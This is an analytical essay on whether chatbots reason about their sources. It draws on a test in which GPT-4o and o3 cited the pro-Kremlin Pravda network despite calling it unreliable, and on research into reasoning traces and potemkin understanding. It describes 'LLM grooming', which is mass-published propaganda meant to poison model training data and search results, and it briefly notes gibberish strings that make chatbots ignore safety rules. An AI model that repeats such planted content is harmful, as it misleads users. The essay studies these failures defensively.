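# Do chatbots reason about their sources, or only imitate reasoning?

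## How a chatbot finds and cites sources, and the test that raised the question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Most can now search the web before they answer, and they link to some of the pages they find. Researchers disagree about whether these systems reason about their sources, by drawing conclusions about which ones deserve trust, or only produce text that looks like such reasoning.

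*Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, July 2025) reports a small test of GPT-4o and o3, two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Both models could state when asked that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is unreliable. GPT-4o still cited the network on five of seven prompts, and o3 on two of seven.

Sophia Freuden and Nina Jankowicz study online influence operations, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models. They found that the models failed to make a very short inference: a claim comes from Pravda, Pravda is unreliable, so other sources are needed to substantiate the claim. They wrote that the models "know" (their quotation marks) the premises but can't connect them to reach the conclusion.

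Freuden and colleagues described three of GPT-4o's answers. Asked whether the atrocities in Bucha were staged, GPT-4o firmly denied it, cited bodies such as the UN, and reported no web search. Asked how well ATACMS, an American missile system, had worked in Ukraine, it searched the web and returned a Pravda article and the false claim that Russian air defences had made the missiles ineffective. Asked about the April 2025 strikes on the city of Sumy, it cited a Pravda article from October 2024 about different strikes on the same city. The researchers concluded that the models do worse on topics that get less coverage. That may well be right, but the Bucha question was both more famous than the other two and answered without a search, so these examples can't show which of those differences explains the better answer.

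The Pravda network, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, is a group of sites that pose as news outlets and mostly republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, puts the network's 2024 output at over 3.6 million articles from about 150 sites. The French agency Viginum documented the operation under the name Portal Kombat, and forensic work on the websites links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, according to DFRLab's tracking dashboard, *The Pravda Network*. The sites are awkward for human readers, with no search function and unreliable scrolling, so researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which Jankowicz runs, suspected that the real audience was the language models that would later train on the text. They named the practice "LLM grooming". Alyukov,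 Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), however, found little evidence of grooming in a small-scale analysis. They pointed instead to data voids, topics with so little reliable material that unreliable pages fill the search results. The network was still publishing in early February 2026, when more than twenty of its sites carried an unsupported story about a call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

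### What seven prompts can establish

GPT-4o cited the network on five of seven prompts (71.4%) and o3 on two of seven (28.6%), but seven prompts are too few to estimate either rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a result, is about 29% to 96% for GPT-4o and about 4% to 71% for o3. GPT-4o might therefore cite the network on fewer than a third of comparable prompts, or on nearly all of them.

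The test also doesn't show that o3 does better than GPT-4o. If both models cited Pravda at the same underlying rate, the probability of a split at least as uneven as five citations to two would be about 0.29, according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. If both models received the same seven prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more suitable. In the case most favourable to o3, it cited Pravda only where GPT-4o did too. The models then differ on three prompts, all in the same direction, and an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. With the same proportions, just fourteen prompts per model would have brought Fisher's p-value to about 0.06, and twenty-one to about 0.01.

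All of this weakens the paper's claims as well as those of o3's defenders. The paper states in a heading that "reasoning" models don't perform better, but seven prompts are too few to show either that or the opposite.

The test has other limits that the intervals don't account for. Freuden and colleagues did not publish the list of prompts or report repeat runs, and a chatbot can search and answer differently when it gets the same question twice. The examples they describe all concern subjects that Russian disinformation targets, so the percentages are not evidence about news questions in general. GPT-4o and o3 are also older models, and OpenAI's guides now point developers to GPT-6.2 Astra.

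The test does establish that a model can describe a source as unreliable and still cite it, since one clear case is enough to show this.

The post also concedes that o3's citations were often less egregious. GPT-4o often put the network's narratives and links into the body of its answer, whereas o3 only listed Pravda articles among its citations. The answer didn't warn the reader what the network was in either of o3's two cases. Repeating a false story and listing a bad link are different failures, but a count of citations scores them the same.

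### From question to citation

Google gives developers an example of how a chatbot gets from a question to a cited answer. A user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. In a line of reasoning, the model writes that it needs the result of the final. It then writes a search query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The search engine returns results, which become part of the text the model reads. The model then writes two sentences, one with a link to Al Jazeera and the other with a link to UEFA. Each link comes with the character positions where the linked passage begins and ends.

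Nobody needs to weigh sources to learn that Spain won, but a question about missile strikes in Ukraine does require it. A judgement about a source could affect the answer at several points, and could also be lost at each of them.

It starts with whether to search at all. Anthropic, in *Web search tool*, describes Claude as searching when a request depends on recent events and answering directly when it draws on stable knowledge. An answer without a search can still repeat propaganda from the training data, but it has no fresh Pravda page to cite. That may be all there is to GPT-4o's good performance on Bucha. (The authors themselves guessed at hand-made guardrails.)

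If the model searches, it has to turn the question into a query. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* explains that when ChatGPT uses outside search companies, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more shorter queries. In its example, a researcher's question about cancer drugs becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and ChatGPT may send more specific queries after it gets the first results. A query could name a trusted news agency, and a follow-up could check who runs an unfamiliar site, but a query that contains only topic words doesn't specify which sources to prefer.

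The next step is retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for documents and adds them to the text the model reads. Companies and developers, rather than the model, make much of the judgement at this step. OpenAI says its ranking is designed to help users find reliable and relevant information, and developers who build on its models can block up to 100 web domains. If a company or developer blocks the Pravda sites, they won't appear in the answers, whether or not the model can reason. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. When a chatbot does use these sites, the cause may partly be a data void, in which the ranking had little else to offer.

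Only part of what a search finds may reach the model. OpenAI limits the space for search text, and newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results for relevance before it reads them. But relevance doesn't show that a source is reliable, since a propaganda article about ATACMS is also relevant to a question about ATACMS. Each result in Anthropic's format has an address, a title, the content and the date the site was last updated, but no field for who is behind the site.

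A model may be able to describe the Pravda network when someone asks about it by name, yet produce nothing that connects a particular web address with the network. It would then have the premise that Pravda is unreliable but lack the premise that the claim comes from Pravda. The inference would be missing because the model failed to identify the page, not because it failed to draw the conclusion. Freuden and colleagues' counts can't show which failure occurred.

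Once the documents are in place, some models write a reasoning trace, the text that comes before the final answer. This is the most natural place to judge a source, because the trace becomes part of the model's input for the text that follows. A sentence identifying a page as part of a disinformation network can affect everything the model writes after it, or have no effect.

GPT-4o and o3 are designed to search differently. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, and an earlier version of OpenAI's guide for developers describes search with such a model as a process with "no internal planning" in which the model "simply passes along the search tool's responses". A reasoning model such as o3 can search in the middle of its trace, analyse the results and search again. This difference fits the pattern in the July test, where GPT-4o put Pravda's narratives into its text and o3 mostly didn't, although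 with only fourteen answers the pattern could be due to chance. GPT-4o also had no separate stretch of text in which to write the inference down before it began to answer. At launch, ChatGPT's search feature ran on a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task. If that was still so in July 2025, the system that described the Pravda network and the system that cited it may have been slightly different models.

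In the last step, the chatbot produces the answer and its citations. A citation doesn't always show where a statement came from, though readers tend to assume it does. OpenAI notes that models often consult more pages than they cite, so a page can influence an answer without being linked. ChatGPT's "Sources" panel also lists "other relevant links" alongside the cited sources, and these may not have contributed to the answer. If o3's Pravda links were of this kind, they would be a fault in the reading list and weak evidence about the reasoning behind the answer. The July post doesn't make clear whether they were.

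### What users see of the reasoning trace

Reading the reasoning trace would help, but the leading companies don't show it. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o3's reasoning, and it still does not return the reasoning text for its current models, though developers can request a summary. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers that it is Paris. The summary before the answer runs to several sentences and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm.

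Anthropic has a similar policy. It explains in *Thinking* that a different model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning, that no setting returns the original, and that recent models return no reasoning text by default. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception, and OpenAI's own gpt-oss models expose their raw reasoning.

So a summary may fail to mention that a source is unreliable because the model never wrote that it was, or because the summarising model left it out. An outsider testing o3 in July 2025 could not tell which had happened.

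Traces are also short-lived. With o3, the system discarded the reasoning text after each turn and kept only the user's messages and the visible answers, so a warning about Pravda that appeared only in the trace was gone by the next question. In a new conversation, even the visible answers are absent unless the user has turned on a memory feature, and the model has to produce the judgement again. So it matters whether a tester asks about the network and about the news in the same conversation. Freuden and colleagues don't specify, though one of their screenshot captions describes GPT-4o as continuing to cite the network after replying that it wouldn't. If that happened within one conversation, the model's input already included its own statement about Pravda, which makes the failure harder to excuse.

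### Recognition, use and citation

Here, recognition means a model stating that a source is unreliable, and implies nothing about inner belief. A model can do this when asked, in which case the question has already brought up the source. It can also do it unprompted, in its reasoning trace, while working on a task about missiles in which nobody has mentioned disinformation. Unprompted recognition is surely harder, and success when asked is poor evidence that a model will do it unprompted.

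A chatbot uses a source when the source's content changes what the answer says, with or without a link, whereas citation is only the link. Strictly, showing use would require knowing what the answer would have been without the page. GPT-4o's ATACMS answer is a fairly safe case of use, since the network's story appeared in the text along with the link. For o3, the July test shows citation, and recognition when asked, but whether o3 used the sources remains a guess.

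A model that calls a source unreliable and relies on it anyway fails to use what it has recognised. Other bad answers occur because the model never recognises the problem. In a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, the chatbots failed to recognise that sites with names like "Boston Times" were Russian propaganda, according to Lawfare. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes chatbots that used the Pravda network's content without disclosing its Russian links, even though the sources they listed included reports documenting those links.

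Citing a bad source is not always a mistake, either. The missing inference concludes that other sources are needed, and an answer can include them and still link to Pravda. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index reports that newer models in its audit still repeated Kremlin-aligned claims, but it accepts that citing such a site need not be a problem if the answer identifies the source and puts its claims in context. A tester who only counts links would mark that answer as a failure.

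People disagree about how to interpret the cases where a real gap remains. Freuden and colleagues called current AIs "systems of naive mimicry and regurgitation", a version of the mimicry view, on which chatbots reproduce the form of reasoning without drawing conclusions from premises. On the unreliable-reasoning view, they do draw conclusions from premises but often fail to apply what they can infer, much as one would expect from the July test. On the wording view, much of the dispute comes from describing models in human terms, starting with that "know" in quotation marks, and plainer descriptions remove or narrow it.

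## The view that chatbots only imitate reasoning

Freuden and colleagues called current chatbots systems of "naive mimicry and regurgitation". In their view, a chatbot takes text from its sources and predicts words that will sound convincing, without checking when an event happened or whether a claim is true. They took GPT-4o's use of an outdated article about Sumy as a sign that the model can't reason about time. They expect chatbots to have similar trouble with satire, and they think the solution is "deeper forms of reasoning, better integrated into the process".

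Their wording is milder than the slogan, though. They write that a model is "often unable" to get from the premises to the conclusion, which also fits the view that chatbots reason badly. o3 usually didn't cite the network, but that may have been luck, or the search may have found better pages, so it doesn't refute the mimicry view. Still, showing that chatbots only imitate reasoning, and don't just often fail at it, takes a further argument about how these systems work.

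### Form without meaning

Before ChatGPT was released, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke, and they define understanding as retrieving i from e. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text, so its training data contains an enormous number of e's but no i's.

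In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this in response to similar messages, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, since it has no way to connect the words with sticks or bears. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

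Proponents of this view also had experimental evidence. BERT, a Google language model, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When Niven and Kao (2019) added versions of the test items with one piece negated, BERT's score fell to chance. It had apparently been relying on words that tended to go with the right answers.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its best-known metaphor in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a stochastic parrot that stitches together pieces of language by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that the coherence of its text is "in the eye of the beholder", because readers can't help looking for a speaker's intent behind fluent language.

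The mimicry view offers a simple explanation of the July test. Articles about the Pravda network often call it a disinformation operation, so a question about the network leads a model to produce that description. A question about ATACMS missiles leads to different text. On this view, the two answers are unconnected, and readers only assume that the model had one in mind when it wrote the other.

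One good reply to the argument from form is that its premise no longer describes how companies train chatbots. Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from Java programs but never sees a compiler or sample inputs and outputs. Developers now give reasoning models problems with checkable answers and adjust the models according to whether their answers are right, which supplies some of the feedback the imagined model lacked. Bender and Koller could respond that a grade is not a communicative intent. That would preserve their definition of meaning but make it less clear what a model without access to meaning should be unable to do.

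It's also unclear how much the argument shows about reasoning, as opposed to understanding. Someone who doesn't know what a "blorg" is can still infer from "blorgs are unreliable" and "this claim comes from a blorg" that the claim needs another source. A very simple computer program could do the same, and the octopus might be excellent at syllogisms without ever learning what a coconut is. The inference that GPT-4o missed doesn't require contact with the world either, although finding out whether ATACMS missiles worked in Ukraine does.

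*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on tasks that resemble invented languages. The models have to produce strings such as "qtojx", which they can hardly have assembled from remembered text. The paper presents its results as evidence that models form abstractions through meaning. But performance was uneven. On one translation task, the answers varied a lot between attempts, and one of Llama's was partly English grammatical notes.

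### The case against reading the trace

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University makes a newer argument, about reasoning traces rather than meaning in general. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (tokens are the words and word pieces that models read and write), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to treating these traces as a record of thought. They consider the habit wishful and poorly supported, and they think it creates false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work.

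People who hold this view begin with how the models are trained. A reasoning model such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, practises on problems with checkable answers. It writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. Typically nothing checks the trace, so a model that makes three mistakes along the way but still arrives at the right number gets the same reward as one that makes none.

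Chatbots' reasoning may resemble human thought only superficially. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment", in which its model R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had suddenly realised something. A person who says "aha" is usually reporting a change that has already happened in their thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing comparable happens in the model, where the only difference after the "aha" is one more token in the text it reads. This may understate the token's effect, since a single word can change everything a model writes afterwards. But they are right that the word alone is not evidence of an insight.

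DeepSeek's development of R1 is a better example. An early version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. The company trained the released model to write more readable traces, which made its answers less accurate, according to Kambhampati and colleagues. They also cite work from their group in which smaller models learned best from R1's long, meandering traces, which human readers found hardest to follow. If the traces helped because they set out good arguments, one might expect the clearer ones to help most.

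### Mazes with the wrong traces

R1's traces run to many pages of ordinary language, and nobody can check them rigorously. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore used traces in which every step can be checked. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, with the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the reasoning trace.

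A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. Each cell has a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm takes the cell with the lowest score, marks it as closed, adds the open neighbouring cells to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The researchers had the algorithm print a line for every cell it added or closed. A model trained on these printouts writes similar lines before its answer, and a program can replay them to check whether they form a legal search that leads to that answer.

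When the researchers trained a model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces, it solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those solutions followed a valid trace. That is a strong link, but the researchers stress that the second figure should be 100% if correct answers depended on valid traces. The link was weaker in a separate experiment with harder mazes, which needed much longer searches than those in the training data. A model solved 16.2% of these mazes, and 51.8% of those solutions had a valid trace.

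Next, they shuffled the traces between problems, so that each maze kept its correct solution but came with the search record of an unrelated maze. The model trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3% of the mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces, while a model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%. None of the traces the swapped-trace model produced was valid. If models benefited from traces by learning the procedure in them, training on swapped traces should have been useless or harmful. Swapped traces had a much larger advantage over correct ones with another type of training maze, where the two models solved 89.1% and 56.2%. Repeat runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

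The researchers also tried mixtures of correct and swapped traces, with 50,000 training mazes. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, but fell in between, to about 60% when three-quarters were swapped. They concluded that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than correctness. The results could also mean that a model trained on correct traces does rely on them, and that a mixture is harmful because the model can't distinguish the correct traces from the swapped ones.

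Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct solutions, didn't fix the traces. The swapped-trace model reached 99.5% accuracy on its own type of maze, compared with 89.6% for its counterpart trained on correct traces. For the model trained on correct traces for the other maze type, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

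The length of a trace can also mislead, because people often take a long trace to mean that a model is thinking hard. Valmeekam and colleagues gave a model 100 "mazes" in which the start and the goal lay in open space, a trivial problem for the search algorithm A*. The model solved five, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The rank correlation between the length of its traces and the difficulty of the problem was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on an unfamiliar type. Length seems to have reflected how unfamiliar the problem was to the model. Kambhampati and colleagues recount a related argument among psychologists. A 2025 study in the journal *PNAS* linked the length of models' traces to the effort that people need for the same problems, and two replies in 2026 disputed the comparison.

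### What the mazes leave open

The swapped-trace model still solves four out of five mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. It can't do that by guessing, and the trace doesn't help, since it describes a different maze. The network must therefore find the path through computations that the trace doesn't show. This is good evidence against reading a trace as a report of how the model got its answer, but it isn't evidence that the model did nothing worth calling reasoning. If anything, it suggests that a model can solve a problem even when its trace is nonsense.

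Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their subtitle suggests. They question only whether users can read meaning into traces, and they leave open how traces help the model. They accept that a trace may sometimes have a meaning that people can interpret, and object only to relying on it. Their position paper gives reasons not to treat a trace as proof that a chatbot has drawn a conclusion, but it doesn't support the claim that chatbots never draw conclusions. If o3 had written "Pravda is unreliable, so I need another source", that sentence alone would not show that o3 had made an inference.

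Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception that matters a great deal for chatbots with web search. They don't count search queries and other calls to outside tools as part of the trace, because something other than the model has to be able to interpret them. If a chatbot finds a Pravda article and then searches for who runs the site, the new query is an action with consequences, and their argument gives no reason to dismiss it.

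Another problem is that the maze models are far smaller than chatbots and were trained only on mazes. They have about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. Chatbots learn from human writing, in which the steps of an argument are usually related to its conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues say they chose small models for control. They also ran the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with about eight billion parameters, which they trained further on 50,000 mazes with the A* traces written out in English. Its results look rather different from those of the smaller models.

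| Percentage of mazes solved | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar maze type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model, mazes with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model, cave-like mazes | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar maze type | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, cave-like mazes | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

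In the pretrained model, correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze that the researchers tested. Swapped traces did no better than solutions alone on four of the five, and on cave-like mazes they did much worse. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main findings, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the original Qwen model, which solved 1.3% of the familiar type. But training on solutions alone did that too, so the improvement can't be credited to the traces. The better reading is that the content of a trace mattered for this model, at least on the mazes with long corridors. (On cave-like mazes, even correct traces were worse than none.)

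This doesn't settle the question for larger models. The researchers note that Qwen may have met maze problems before, and Kambhampati and colleagues report a question-answering study by their group that suggests the opposite. Pretrained Llama and Qwen models were trained on correct answers paired with either correct or incorrect traces, and those trained on incorrect traces did better. However, both results concern what a model can learn from during training, which is a different question from whether a finished chatbot uses what it has just written.

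### Traces as additions to the prompt

If traces don't help by spelling out an argument, they must help in some other way. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculative direction, that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. Let T be a task and PA some extra text, a "prompt augmentation". The proposal is that for many tasks there is a PA for which

$$P(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T+PA),\,T)) > P(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T),\,T))$$

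Here LLM(x) is what the model writes after the input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text than without it. Training then teaches the model to produce a useful PA for each task. This text need not make sense to people. Researchers have found strings of gibberish that make chatbots ignore their safety rules, so text can strongly affect a model without having a readable meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that traces work by bringing an unfamiliar problem closer to what the model saw in training.

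This is a useful reminder that a helpful trace may not be sound. But it is less convincing as an alternative to reasoning, because a sound argument also satisfies the inequality. Suppose T is the question about ATACMS and PA is the sentence "this article comes from a disinformation network." If adding the sentence makes a good answer more likely, it counts as a prompt augmentation, and the obvious explanation for its effect is what the sentence means. The inequality captures only that extra text helps, which all sides accept, and not why it helps.

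### Definitions without application

The closest parallel to the Pravda case comes from research on concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and acknowledged this when asked. They named such failures after Potemkin villages, the fake façades of Russian legend.

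The paper's argument starts from exams. An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. In the paper's notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that no person could get entirely right without the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f agrees with f* on everything in S but differs from it elsewhere. In that case, an exam result that would be convincing from a person shows little about the model's understanding.

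To measure this, the researchers tested seven models, all now old, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing examples under constraints, and 40% of the time at editing examples. They misclassified examples about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

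On the mimicry view, this looks like the July test on a larger scale. A model can produce the textbook definition because textbooks contain it, but then can't apply it. The Pravda case differs slightly, because Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish concepts from facts, and "Pravda is unreliable" is a fact. The concept would be something like "unreliable source", and applying it would include not relying on such a source.

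*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison with people. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use them, so a correct definition may not show understanding in humans either. The researchers didn't test any people on their tasks. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, which is probably right for rhymes but less obvious for game theory. The post also objects that doubling the rates makes them look bigger, and it halves the rates for all three tasks, although the paper had doubled only the one for classification. Its author still takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly and doubts that people would do as poorly, which seems fair.

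Another of the paper's results is harder to reconcile with the mimicry view. The researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time, so at least this kind of incoherence isn't inherent to language models. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when models had to write new questions on a concept, answer them and grade the answers, and R1 was among the worst at editing examples.

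How much these failures show depends on what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. The first system understands falling objects better if understanding means performing well, but the second does if understanding depends on what goes on inside a system. Potemkin results are direct evidence only against understanding in the sense of performance. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside, because a system can have the right kind of internal process and still make many mistakes.

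Newer work suggests that the gap between stating and applying is real but uneven. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ability to identify what characters in a story think or know with their ability to use this to answer questions about behaviour. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right, a larger gap than any in the potemkin study. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. Various interventions also recovered part of the missing performance. A general inability to apply what they can state would not explain why models succeed in applying it on some tasks and fail on others.

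## The view that chatbots reason but apply it unreliably

Uneven results make more sense if models can draw an inference but often fail to. On this view, GPT-4o was able to conclude that a Pravda article needs support from other sources, but something about the task kept it from doing so when the question was about missiles. People who hold this view can agree that the answer was bad, but they deny that one bad answer, or five out of seven, shows that the ability is missing.

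### Competence and performance

The view borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but made a slip. In contrast, someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

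Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that researchers almost never made this distinction when they compared people with machines, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean either that they don't know about gravity or that they can't control their hands well. So psychologists found a test that doesn't involve hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated without support. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which showed that they already knew about gravity.

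Sometimes a failure persists after the obstacle that might excuse it is removed. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers don't start speaking English, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

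To make a comparison fair, Firestone advises giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same thing in both. One of his experiments gave people a machine's limits. Image-recognition programs had given certain patterns of visual noise the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". The programs had to choose from a fixed list and couldn't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a short list of labels, people chose the machine's label more often than they would have by chance.

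A fair human version of the July test would give people the same question about ATACMS missiles and the same search results as GPT-4o, and have them write an answer with links straight away, without looking up who runs each site. Some of them would surely cite Pravda. Freuden and colleagues made no such comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

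*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide what a language model is capable of. This seems similar to the way an infant's clumsy hands can hide what the infant knows.

### Why a capable model might still cite a bad source

The simplest explanation is that nothing prompts the model to check who published its sources. A question about how well a missile worked contains no hint that the publisher matters, and a model can answer it from the search results without producing any text about who wrote them.

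Instructions and training may also favour giving an answer even when the sources are poor. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and a user who wanted a figure could well rate "I found only one article about this, and it comes from a propaganda site" as unhelpful, even though it may be the best possible reply.

Models also readily repeat wording from the pages they retrieve, and the false claim about air defences is already written in fluent sentences. The model's parameters contain the information that Pravda is unreliable, but little on the page prompts the model to use it. The claim can therefore end up in the answer without anything like a decision to trust it.

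The fault behind a bad link may lie outside the model's text. If a separate component chooses the citations, for example by matching finished sentences to pages on similar topics, a bad link mainly shows that this component needs a better filter. Alyukov and colleagues remark that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. This would be odd if the chatbots had worked from those sources, but it might be expected if a program had chosen them by topic.

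Sometimes chatbots also have little else to cite. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the case of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 pilot who died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih while training Ukrainian forces. Russian state media had made the story up. The only Jepp Hansen previously mentioned online was an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a search would have turned up little to contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. Removing a bad site doesn't provide a reliable one to cite instead. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda outlets.

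The audit by Alyukov and colleagues partly fits this explanation. Its 13 prompts ranged from famous, widely debunked claims to details that appeared only in Pravda's own stories, and almost all of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from the narrow prompts. But all four chatbots received the same prompts, and nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. A data void alone can't explain that difference, so Copilot's search engine or its way of attaching links presumably mattered too.

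Those 34 answers also show that chatbots can cite a source without endorsing it. Only four used the Pravda pages to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation, while about a third presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". That is much better than the number of links suggests, but it still isn't good. Only one of the 30 explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, so many readers would have learned that the claim was doubtful without learning that the outlet was unreliable.

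Some of these explanations excuse the model more than others. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a paper on how learners generalise, notes that a failure of performance need not mean a failure of competence, especially when its cause has nothing to do with the ability in question. Someone whose view of a page is blocked still knows how to read. A faulty link-matching program is an obstacle of this kind. The lack of a prompt to check is much less clearly one, because a large part of reasoning well about sources is noticing when to check, as fact checkers do without being prompted. If most of the bad answers have this cause, defenders of the view can still say that the model can draw a two-step inference, but they must concede that it lacks a habit that matters more to its users.

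### People who know better

People also fail to apply what they know about sources. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, university students and professional fact checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The fact checkers soon left a site to see what others said about it. Historians and students tended to stay on the page, and often judged it by its logo, its design or its description of itself. Historians evaluate sources for a living, so they presumably can reason about them but didn't carry that skill over to a new setting.

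Psychologists have also studied the sleeper effect. A message from a discredited source has little influence at first, because people discount it, but it can become more persuasive over the following weeks. The usual explanation is that people remember the claim and forget where it came from. Experiments don't always produce the effect.

The sleeper effect only loosely resembles what GPT-4o did, since the web address of the Pravda article was presumably still in its input as it wrote. Training is a closer parallel, because a model that learns from an enormous number of pages may retain a claim without retaining which site made it.

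These human cases show that someone can misuse a source and still be able to reason about it, but they don't show that chatbots can reason, because a system that only imitated human writing might reproduce human lapses too. The unreliable-reasoning view needs positive evidence that chatbots can reason.

### Machine-checked proofs

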